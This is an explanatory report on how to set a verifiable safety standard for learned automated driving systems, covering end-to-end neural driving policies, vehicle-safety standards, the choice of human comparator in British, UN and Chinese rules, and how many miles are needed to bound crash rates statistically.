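# Setting a Verifiable Safety Standard for Learned Driving Systems

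## Learned driving policies and why they cannot be inspected in full

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, with no human driving, within the conditions it was designed for. Engineers call these conditions, which include roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain (ODD). According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the American robotaxi company's cars have driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver, and companies in the United States, Britain and China are testing or selling rival systems. In most of these systems, trained neural networks now determine where the car goes. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its constants, called weights, come from an automatic fitting process on recorded or simulated driving rather than from a programmer.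 When such a car does something odd, its maker usually cannot point to the responsible line of code. A regulator, insurer or court therefore needs other grounds for judging whether the car is safe enough, and the difficulty is finding ones that somebody outside the company could check.

### From separate modules to one network

The older design is a pipeline of modules. Perception finds and labels the objects around the car, prediction estimates where each will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. The driving policy turns what the car perceives into what it does, and in the pipeline programmers wrote much of it by hand. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that each module in this design has a clear objective and that engineers can trace failures fairly well. The design's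 weakness is in the connections between modules. Engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the planner then works from a summary that omits some of what the sensors recorded.

An end-to-end policy is a single trained network, or a jointly trained chain of networks, that turns sensor data into a planned path or a steering command. It can be written as a(t) = π(o(t−k), …, o(t), g; θ), where the o's are recent sensor readings, g is the route, θ is the set of weights and a(t) is the action. In imitation, the simplest kind of training, a computer adjusts θ to reduce the average difference between the network's output and what a human driver did in the same recording. Guan and colleagues describe the standard problem with imitation, which is that small errors compound. An error puts the car in a position that is rare in the recordings, and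 the network's next error there is larger. Developers therefore add examples of recovery, or use reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in a simulator and the weights are adjusted according to a score for each outcome.

An "end-to-end" driving system can still have separate modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, who uses the term for a way of training in which error signals travel back through the whole network, however many modules it has. The systems on the road differ mostly in how much structure their makers keep.

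In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), described one large network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next action, with no explicit step that lists vehicles or road edges. Tesla opened a robotaxi service using this approach in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2025. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with more explicit structure. A fast encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical codes, while a slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both to generate the car's path. Waymo trains these parts jointly, and a separate onboard layer checks every path before the car follows it.

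Vision-language-action models add a language model to the policy, so that the same network can drive and produce text about the scene. NVIDIA's open model for developers, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion weights. Of these, 32 billion are in a "reasoner" that takes in video from up to seven cameras, and 2 billion are in an "action expert" that converts the reasoner's internal state into a path. The press release *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) describes a model of 40 billion weights from a supplier whose driving systems are in more than 250,000 production cars, though those cars do not necessarily run the new model. In its VLA 2.0, the Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) removed the language step between vision and action to increase speed. XPENG's system still needs a supervising human, so it is not yet an ADS in the sense used here.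 Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end policies, planned robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and hands-off driver assistance in consumer cars from 2027, according to a timetable published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

How much structure a learned driving system needs to be safe is disputed. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios also noted that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has the longest record. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, has the opposite commercial interest but agrees with much of this. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said that a developer cannot just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear,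 and that the architecture has to support a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Counting the inputs

The most direct way to check a machine, trying every input, is impossible for a driving system because even a crude camera can produce too many different images. A camera with 32 by 32 pixels, each either black or white, is far cruder than any on a car, yet it can produce 2^1024 different images, or about 10^308. A computer that had tested a billion billion images per second since the Big Bang, roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, would have tested about 4 × 10^35 of them. A still modest camera with 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce 256^10,000 images, a number with about 24,000 digits.

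A policy needs a sequence of images, since a still picture does not show whether the cyclist is moving. For three seconds of video from the 100-by-100 camera at ten frames a second, the number of possible inputs has about 722,000 digits, thirty times as many as for a single image. Real inputs are far larger. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that Wayve's early model had to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second. Elluswamy put the input to Tesla's network at about two billion tokens (units of data) for thirty seconds of driving, from which the network must produce roughly two tokens, for the next steering and acceleration.

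Nearly all of those images are visual noise that no road will ever present, so a tester might reasonably ignore them and count traffic situations instead, but there are still too many of those to test. If twenty quantities describe a situation (such as the speed of the car ahead, the distance to the crossing and the height of the sun) and ten values of each are enough, there are 10^20 situations. A simulator that ran a million per second would need about three million years to test them all.

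Even this leaves out what the other people on the road do next. If five of them each brake, hold their speed or accelerate once a second for ten seconds, every starting situation branches into 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, continuations. Their choices also depend on the car. If it edges forward at a junction, the oncoming driver may slow down or may sound the horn and keep going. The tester therefore cannot decide which continuations matter without knowing what the policy will do, and a new software release can change what it does.

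Engineers don't test a bridge with every possible weight, because physics gives them good reason to expect that a bridge that holds 30 tonnes and 40 tonnes will also hold 35. Training gives no comparable assurance that a network that brakes correctly in two similar scenes will also do so in a scene between them. Mathematical proofs can cover a whole range of inputs at once, without testing each one, but unlike testing by the mile, they require an exact statement of the property to prove.

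### Nothing to check the weights against

If there are too many inputs to check, an inspector might examine the network itself. The developer can read the weights, and anyone can download Alpamayo's. The number of weights is not really the obstacle, because a computer can read all 34 billion quickly, though a person reading one per second would need more than a thousand years.

Learned driving policies are hard to inspect because an inspection needs a specification to compare the system with. Ordinary vehicle software has one. If the brake-pedal sensor reads above a certain value, for example, the brake lights must come on, and a reviewer can check the code against that requirement. The matching requirement for a driving policy would be something like "brake for pedestrians". To check the policy's weights against it, the reviewer would need a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values.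 The definition would have to include a child half hidden by a bin and a man under an umbrella, but exclude a runner in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Nobody has such a definition, and if anyone did, the programmers could have written it into the software and would have had much less need to train a network.

The term "safe gap" is also imprecise. The British Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. A human learner understands this, but the rule does not specify a distance in metres. Elluswamy gives a similar example to explain why Tesla changed its design. A car meets a large puddle on a two-way road, the view ahead is clear, and it is sensible to go round the puddle through the oncoming lane. To code this, a programmer would have to state how much risk in the oncoming lane is worth taking to avoid a given amount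 of discomfort from the puddle, at every speed and visibility. Tesla found that it could not write such trade-offs down well, so it had the network learn them from human driving. This may well improve the driving, but the trade-off now exists only in the network's weights, and outsiders have no document in which to read it and object.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a system's makers intend and what they have specified. According to the paper, the gap arises because developers do not set a network's parameters directly and cannot follow how so many of them combine, and because the surroundings in which the system must work are too complex to specify adequately. The paper concludes that this makes established requirement-based testing impossible. That holds for the system's safety as a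 whole, but it is too strong as a general statement, since a tester can still check the requirements that do exist, such as "stop at a red light".

Developers can inspect some of what a learned driving system computes. Tesla's network can also output a three-dimensional map of occupied space, the traffic lights, or a plain-language account of its decision, and Elluswamy says this gives "some guarantees" of safety. But a correct map shows only that the information was available somewhere in the network, not whether the steering command depended on it. The same doubt applies to the reasoning text of a vision-language-action model. Waymo's design allows more inspection because its encoder produces an explicit list of objects that engineers can compare with what was in the street. However, the encoder also passes learned codes to the decoder, so even a perfect list is only part of what the decoder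 acts on. The layer that checks the finished paths against physical limits and traffic law is itself "AI-based", according to Waymo.

### What the vehicle-safety standards assume

The car industry had safety standards long before it had learned policies. The central one, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, for example because a sensor dies, a memory cell flips or a programmer makes a mistake. Engineers list the possible hazards and grade each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could still control the car. They use the grades to set requirements for hardware and software. Testers then check the software against those requirements and measure how much of the code their tests have run.

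All of this still makes sense for the brakes, the power supply and the computer that runs the network, but it rests on assumptions that fail for the network's own output. A fault analysis would find no malfunction in a policy that steers towards a pedestrian while every circuit works and every multiplication is correct. The coverage measure also loses its meaning, because processing one image runs practically all of the network's code, so the test report could show almost complete coverage after a single image. Control by the driver doesn't apply either, because an ADS drives without one.

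A companion standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It defines its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits in the performance of the system's parts, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Its introduction says acceptable safety requires that neither failures nor insufficiencies leave an unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 describes a learned policy's errors much better than ISO 26262 does, but its method depends on finding the conditions that trigger the insufficiency and arguing that few dangerous ones remain unfound. With a trained network, the trigger may be some combination of texture, angle and background that, unlike low sun, has no name, and retraining can remove it and create another elsewhere. Waymo, which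 has more driverless experience than most, writes that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road" and relies on simulation to find more of them. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

The document written for AI components is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO uses to issue guidance before a full standard is ready. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, meaning wrong answers from a working network. According to its scope statement, the document provides properties of AI systems from which a developer can construct a convincing safety claim, but does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The developer therefore still has to build the argument, and somebody still has to decide whether it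 is convincing. Guidance for an AI element works best when the element is small, such as a pedestrian detector, and engineers can derive its permitted error rate from the needs of the whole car. With an end-to-end policy, one network does all the driving and the requirement on the element is just "drive safely", which leaves the original problem unsolved. ISO marked this document for revision too, in February 2026.

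The older standards are still useful. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need supplements where machine learning does the perceiving and deciding. UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, which cover the safety argument for the whole automated vehicle, are attempts at such a supplement.

### What would make a standard verifiable

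Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a product meets its written requirements, from validation, which is checking that a product that meets them does what people need. If a car is required to keep 1.5 metres from cyclists, engineers can verify this by measuring the distance. Checking whether 1.5 metres is enough on a windy hill is validation. Because of the semantic gap, most of a learned policy's safety has to be validated. There is no written requirement to compare the product with, so the evidence has to come from how the car drives.

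A standard can be easy to verify and still establish little about safety. Schnitzer and colleagues, who developed their method on a driverless regional train, break down each concern about an AI component into requirements with a yes-or-no answer. One example is that a given number of independent experts have reviewed and approved the reasons for the model's design. An auditor can quickly confirm that this happened, but the train may still fail to detect a person on the track.

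In this report, a verifiable safety standard has three parts. The first is a comparator to judge the ADS against, which is a human driver, real or modelled. In the United Nations rules of 2026, this is a "competent and careful" driver. The second is a way to measure both on the same scale, such as injury crashes per million miles on the same kinds of road. The third is a decision rule, fixed in advance, that a third party can apply to the measurements and reach the same answer as the developer. A simple rule would be to pass the system if U < h, where h is the comparator's crash rate and U is a cautious upper estimate of the ADS's rate that allows for luck in a limited number of miles. "Verifiable" here means that an outsider can check the result, which requires neither a mathematical proof nor an understanding of the weights.

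Most public claims about driverless cars lack at least one part of a verifiable safety standard. In December 2025 Waymo claimed a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. That claim has a comparator and a measure, but no threshold, set beforehand, at which the cars would have failed. Waymo also says it uses its own safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk" before it releases new software. The choice of comparator also matters more than the form of the rule suggests. If h is the crash rate of all drivers, it includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so an ADS can pass while driving worse than a sober, attentive person would on the same trip.

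## Choosing the human driver who sets the bar

Drunk, tired and distracted drivers raise the average crash rate, so a standard based on that average is easier for an ADS to meet. Let h be the crash rate of all drivers, s the share of crashes that impaired or distracted drivers cause, and m the share of miles that they drive. Everyone else then crashes at the rate h × (1 − s)/(1 − m). Suppose, for illustration, that impaired and distracted drivers cause 40% of fatal crashes on 5% of the miles. The rate for sober, attentive drivers is then 0.60/0.95, or about 63%, of the average. An ADS that matched the average would cause fatal crashes about 58% more often than these drivers do.

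A sober and attentive driver may still follow too closely or take a bend too fast, so recent British and United Nations rules use a competent and careful driver as the standard. Some people would go further and compare the system with the best drivers. Others would leave humans out and set an absolute limit on risk, such as a maximum number of injury crashes per million miles.

### What the British law commissions heard

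The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, asked developers, insurers, road-safety groups and others to choose among three standards, and reported the answers in *Automated Vehicles* (2022). An ADS would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a "fault accident", or safer overall than the average driver. Of the 89 who answered, 24 chose the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and 5 the driver who does not cause a fault accident. The other 38 wanted a variation on these or something different.

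Supporters of using the average driver as the bar argued mainly that delaying deployment would do harm. Five AI, a developer, warned that too high an initial standard would be impossible to meet, or to prove, before deployment, and that the public would go without the benefits in the meantime. An ADS that is only 5 or 10% safer than people prevents some injuries, and its makers can improve it once it is in use. Accident statistics also give at least a rough figure for the average driver. Mobileye, which develops self-driving systems, estimated one accident per 50,000 hours of driving in the United States and called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

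Respondents who started from the average disagreed about how far above it to set the bar. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested starting at about 5% better and asking for another 5% every other year, while the Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre on the same categories of road. Reimer's schedule would take 28 years to reach 75%.

The commissions saw a problem with using the average driver as the bar. A regulator would have to accept an occasional crash of the kind that drunk or disqualified drivers cause, as long as the total stayed low enough. Society does not treat a death caused by a drunk driver as a normal part of motoring. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving, but an ADS leaves no driver to punish. KPMG added that an error in an algorithm can spread in a way that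 a human error cannot. Every car in a fleet runs the same policy, so a mistake in that policy is present in all of them.

The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents and the insurer Direct Line were among those who expected more than average driving. Cycling UK made the competent and careful driver standard close to a test by proposing that an ADS should never drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test. Thatcham Research proposed comparing an ADS with a competent driver in a car with the most advanced driver assistance available in the UK. If the assistance works, this sets a higher bar than the competent driver alone, and the bar rises as ordinary cars improve.

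The few who preferred a driver with no at-fault accidents thought this standard would be easier to quantify. But most people cause no crash in any given year, so the standard means little unless it specifies a time period. An ADS could also meet it while often failing to avoid crashes that other people cause.

Transport for London thought all three standards too low, because its own policy aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from the city's transport network by 2041. The research project Driverless Futures? cited early findings that a sizeable part of the public wants self-driving cars to be at least a hundred times safer than conventional ones, as trains and aircraft are. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety and the research company TRL suggested setting the standard as a predicted collision rate per million miles. Such an absolute limit would not loosen if human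 driving got worse, and the regulator would not have to decide who counts as careful. But someone would still have to choose the number, and human crash rates are the obvious basis for it. A single number would also be lenient on motorways and strict in towns, where people have more injury collisions per mile.

The commissions concluded that the choice was political, because it depends on which risks the public will accept. They recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a measurable standard before authorising any vehicle. They expected the standard to be useful mostly after deployment, when a regulator could compare it with what happened on the road.

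### The wording that governments chose

Parliament settled part of the question in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires ministers to frame their safety principles so that authorised vehicles drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The country's roads must also be safer with the vehicles than without them.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted international rules with almost the same comparator. An ADS must match or exceed a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reported, and the rules have support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States. The full phrase is "competent and careful human driver". According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which quotes the draft, the rules introduce this level of safety "as a general concept", and they attach no crash rate or percentile to it. The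 ADS must also operate without unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *UN automated driving regulation*. This second requirement has no numerical threshold either, but it does not compare the ADS with a human driver. An ADS could therefore match the human driver's crash rate and still fail, for example by creating a hazard that people do not, such as stopping dead in front of a fire engine.

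China's mandatory standard, which the government approved on 30 July 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. CCTV Finance, the state broadcaster's business channel, reported in *自动驾驶安全底线来了自动驾驶开车水平不能比人差* (2026) that an ADS must reach at least the level of "a qualified and attentive human driver" and must not create unreasonable safety risks for others. Read literally, this is closer to the sober and attentive driver than to the UN's comparator, because it has no separate word for caution. The difference may be small in practice, because China's standard comes with a uniform set of test scenarios, and assessors will probably rely on those more than on how the standard describes the driver.

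### Ten behaviours in place of a number

The British government had to choose between "equivalent to" and "higher than", and in its draft Statement of Safety Principles of 17 June 2026 it chose "equivalent to". The draft then describes careful and competent driving through ten principles. In shortened form, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
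3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the territory in which they operate.

When the Department for Transport asked what careful and competent driving was, in a call for evidence and six workshops, members of the public described behaviours such as anticipating hazards and seldom mentioned outcomes. Meanwhile, British driving-test officials had adapted their examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles.

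Two people, one in the call for evidence and one in the workshops, had proposed a numerical standard instead, such as "x% fewer collisions" than human drivers or performance like that of the safest y% of them. The department declined for several reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. A collision rate also becomes known only after the vehicles have been authorised and are on the road.

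These are good reasons for not requiring a number at authorisation, but weaker reasons for having none at all, because ministers must also publish a yearly report on how the fleet has performed. The law commissions wanted a measurable standard mainly for this later stage. Under the current draft, ministers will have to report whether the fleet is as safe as careful and competent drivers, but they will have no figure for how often such drivers crash. The industry body techUK nevertheless supports the choice of behaviours over targets. Its *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* calls the standard "genuinely demanding" and asks for more guidance on what it means. In comments on a European draft, the European Transport Safety Council instead wanted regulators to use recent accident data for the area and service in question, and to set the criteria above the level of safety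 that those data show.

The department's approach assumes that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. A driving examiner makes a similar inference about a learner after a short drive. The examiner can rely on people being alike in relevant ways, and someone who notices one pedestrian at a crossing will usually notice the next. This may not hold for a trained network, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about an ADS than about a person, unless the test covers far more situations.

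The department argued that nobody has defined a standard higher than "careful and competent", and industry respondents called such a standard unmeasurable. But the department's call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either, so this objection applies to both standards. Its better arguments are that a stricter British rule would depart from the UN's and would delay deployment, along with any lives that deployment saves. Public support for the careful and competent standard is only moderate. When an earlier government proposed it, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Participants in the department's 2026 workshops liked the standard better once they understood that it was higher than average driving, and the consultancy DG Cities found that an even higher one could significantly increase support for the vehicles.

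Principle 10 comes closest to defining the careful and competent driver. Under it, anyone who compares a vehicle with human drivers should use data that represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", in comparable places and circumstances. A developer therefore could not rely on a comparison with the average American driver. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober, attentive and within the speed limit. Without that figure, a developer can only estimate the crash rate of such drivers, and the estimate depends on m, as in the calculation at the start of this section.

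The consultation closed in September 2026, and Parliament has to approve the final statement before it takes effect.

### A model driver, a list of behaviours, or both

The UN rules left open how a manufacturer should show that its system is as safe as a competent and careful driver. On 31 May 2026 Britain proposed an explanation for the official guidance. As the summary in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes it, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and they may do so with a reference driver, with behaviours, or in some other way. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum.)

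A reference driver is a formula or simulation of how an attentive human would react. If a car cuts in ahead, the assessor can calculate whether the simulated human would have avoided a crash and require the ADS to avoid it too. This gives a definite answer, but only in situations that somebody has modelled, and the answer is only as good as the model. An earlier UN regulation on lane-keeping systems contains two such models. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines how competent and careful such models really are. The assessor can instead use behaviours, checking whether the ADS does what careful drivers do, such as slowing down near a school. Behaviours cover more of ordinary driving, but two assessors may disagree about whether a car slowed down enough.

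A fuller version of the amendment, in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on the competent and careful driver, would let manufacturers use one approach or a combination, depending on the system and on how they argue for its safety, without presuming that any one approach is better. It would advise manufacturers who use data on real driver populations to select, process and interpret the data appropriately. A separate proposal with the same title would make clear that the guidance adds no requirements and that its examples are not compulsory.

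One argument for this flexibility is that an end-to-end policy and a system of separate modules may need different evidence. Another is that a fixed reference driver would encourage developers to tune their systems to it. Flexibility also fits the rest of the rules. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's delegate explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

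If each manufacturer decides what "competent and careful" means for its own system, outsiders will struggle to check the result. Two equally safe cars can receive different verdicts, and a third party cannot apply one rule to both. The choice matters most where the approaches disagree. An ADS might brake as promptly as the reference driver in every modelled conflict and still pass cyclists too closely. Only an assessment of behaviour would find that fault. Requiring both approaches would close the gap, but it would mean more work for manufacturers and approval authorities. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the complete guidance went to UNECE's working party on automated vehicles for its session of 14–18 September 2026. The working party has since set up a workshop where governments and industry can compare interpretations,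 according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### What "the best drivers" could mean

One way to define a better driver is by a professional qualification. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering setting the bar for automated lane-keeping systems at a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Participants in the British workshops liked the idea of using the advanced driving exam. Either would give assessors a concrete standard, but an exam measures what people can do while somebody is watching, not how often they look at their phones at other times. Crash records do not establish that professionals are better drivers, either. Buses are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, as respondents told the law commissions, but they also differ from cars in size, speed and route.

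The best driver could instead be an ideal one who never errs. The Department for Transport mentions an operator that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who does not get distracted or tired. But even a driver with perfect attention and no reaction time can hit someone. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop, so it will hit a child who runs out 10 metres ahead. At 26 miles per hour it would stop in time. Mobileye told the law commissions that the safest vehicle is the one that never leaves the garage, so even an ideal driver must accept some risk to make a journey. Whether that driver would already have slowed to 26 depends on how much journey time they would give up for safety, which perfect attention does not determine.

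A third definition uses a share of real drivers, such as the safest tenth. These drivers are hard to identify because crashes are rare. Suppose drivers average one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which equals Mobileye's 50,000 hours at an average city speed of ten miles per hour. An average driver who covers 13,000 miles a year for twenty years can then expect 0.52 crashes in 260,000 miles. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none is e^(−0.52), or about 59%. For a driver with half the average crash rate, the chance is 77%, which is too small a difference to tell the two drivers apart by their crash records.

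Even if crash risk varies widely among drivers, a clean record is a poor way to identify the best ones. The table below assumes three groups of drivers who all drive the same distance. The numbers are invented but average one crash per 500,000 miles.

| | Safest 10% | Middle 80% | Riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rate, relative to the average | 0.2 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Share of all crashes | 2% | 68% | 30% |
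| Chance of a clean record over 260,000 miles | 90% | 64% | 21% |
| Share of all drivers with a clean record | 14% | 82% | 3% |

The riskiest tenth of drivers have fifteen times as many crashes as the safest tenth, yet the safest tenth make up only 14% of drivers with clean records. Drivers with clean records would go on to crash at 83% of the average rate, so using them to set the bar would lower the permitted crash rate by only about a sixth. A clean record would have to cover 2.3 million miles, or 177 years of driving, to be twenty times as likely for a driver in the safest group as for one in the middle group.

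In the same example, nine out of ten drivers are safer than average, because the riskiest tenth raise the average crash rate. An ADS that matched or slightly beat the average would therefore still be less safe than most drivers. To match the safest tenth, its crash rate would have to be 80% below average.

Researchers can measure how unequal the risk is without knowing which drivers are safe. If all drivers had the same crash rate, the variance of their crash counts would equal the mean, which is 0.52 in the example. The three groups raise the variance to 0.65, and researchers could detect the excess in a large enough set of records. A statistician can use this excess to estimate how crash rates are distributed across the population, including the rate of the safest tenth. A regulator could therefore set the bar at a percentile without identifying the drivers in it. The estimate is fragile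 for the safest drivers, because they have almost no crashes and the result depends heavily on the shape of distribution that the statistician assumes. In real records, some of the excess also comes from differences in mileage, roads and reporting.

Near-crashes and habits such as following distance offer more data than crashes alone. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of SHRP2, an American collection of recordings from volunteers' cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Such measures might make it possible to rank drivers after months instead of lifetimes. However, the study distinguished events rather than people,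 and someone who keeps a good distance on the motorway may still be dangerous at junctions.

### When a better average hides a worse risk

All the comparators so far can be reduced to a single crash rate, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected to relying on a single rate. A lower total can hide a higher risk for some people, such as pedestrians or children. Suppose that children on foot account for 5 of every 100 serious injuries in a city, and that an ADS fleet doubles their risk while halving everyone else's. Total serious injuries fall from 100 to 57.5, so the fleet passes a test that requires only a lower total, even though serious injuries to children on foot rise from 5 to 10.

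A total can hide a larger increase in risk to one group in some places than in others. Transport for London told the law commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries in the city in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. With that mix, a fleet that prevented every death and serious injury among car occupants would still increase the total if it raised the risk to the others by a fifth. On a motorway, where almost nobody walks, the total barely reflects the risk to pedestrians.

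One reply is that rejecting the fleet would also leave people injured, since in the example 47.5 other people escape serious injury for every 5 additional children who are hurt. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders similarly warned the commissions that delay would cause "needless casualties". But adding up injuries treats everyone's risk as interchangeable, and the children did not choose the new risk and are not the ones riding in the vehicles. Driverless Futures? expected the public to object if the safety gains went mainly to the people using the vehicles.

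Another reply is that the trade-off may not occur. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's claims of large reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If those claims are right, Waymo's fleet has not moved risk from its passengers to these groups as a whole. But the figures do not separate children from adults, and the department cautions that the findings come from one operator and may not hold for others.

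A regulator can also write the protection into the standard, as the British draft tries to do. Under Principle 6, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all" while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". These phrases do not quite agree, since the second would permit a proportionate increase. Principle 7 adds that the vehicles should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, children and others at risk. Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, argue that "be considerate around" sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard it is meant to express.

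A stricter version would apply the decision rule to each group separately, so that the ADS passes only if its cautious upper estimate is below the human rate for pedestrians, for children and so on. This answers Koopman's objection, but it needs much more evidence. If children suffer 5% of the injuries, observing a given number of injuries to children takes twenty times as many miles as observing that number among everyone. Testing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a fleet that had made nobody less safe would have a 64% chance of appearing to harm at least one group. The regulator would therefore have to name a few groups in advance and rely on some other kind of evidence to protect smaller ones, such as wheelchair users.

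## How much driving would prove a crash rate

The upper estimate U of the ADS's crash rate falls as the fleet drives further, so we can calculate how far the fleet must drive before U drops below the human rate h and meets the decision rule U < h. That distance is a few million miles for ordinary crashes and at least hundreds of millions of miles for deaths.

### From no crashes to an upper bound

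Suppose a fleet crashes at a constant average rate of λ per mile and no crash makes another more or less likely. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The expected number of crashes in n miles is λn, and the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!. The probability of no crashes is therefore e^(−λn).

A fleet that drives n miles without a crash may be very safe or may have been lucky. The 95% upper bound on its crash rate, U, is the rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash. At a rate of λ crashes per mile, that chance is e^(−λn). Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so U is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is no higher than h, the fleet must drive about 3/h miles without a crash.

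If the rule allows one crash, the distance rises to 4.74/h miles, because e^(−λn) × (1 + λn) equals 5% when λn is 4.74. The regulator has to set both the distance and the permitted number of crashes before the test starts. If a developer aims for 3/h miles without a crash but extends the test to 4.74/h miles after one crash, a system whose rate is exactly h would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that chance again.

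The human rates come from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the latest figure for a full year. For less severe crashes, the latest counts are in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), which gives 1,676,700 injury crashes and 6,180,241 police-reported crashes of all kinds in 3.294 trillion miles. The last column of the table uses a comparator with one fifth of the average rate, like the safest tenth of drivers in the previous section's invented example.

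| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no event | Miles needed with one event | Miles needed with no event, comparator at one fifth of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.10 | 272 million | 431 million | 1.36 billion |
| Injury crash | 50.9 | 5.9 million | 9.3 million | 29 million |
| Police-reported crash | 188 | 1.6 million | 2.5 million | 8.0 million |

Dividing the permitted rate by five multiplies the required distance by five, but this understates the difficulty of matching the best drivers. An ADS twice as safe as the comparator in the last column would have 0.11 deaths per 100 million miles. That is an average of 1.5 deaths over 1.36 billion miles, so its chance of passing with none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. To give this system about an 80% chance of passing, the regulator would have to allow up to twelve deaths in 8.8 billion miles. Police-reported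 crashes are 170 times as common as deaths, so the same test based on crashes would take about 52 million miles.

A low rate of injury crashes does not prove that an ADS will cause few deaths. Human drivers have about 46 injury crashes for each fatal one, and if an ADS had the same ratio, its fatal crash rate could be estimated from its injury crash rate. But the ratio depends on which mistakes a driver makes. A policy that avoided nearly all low-speed collisions but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at 50 miles per hour would have few injury crashes, but more fatal crashes for each injury crash than human drivers have.

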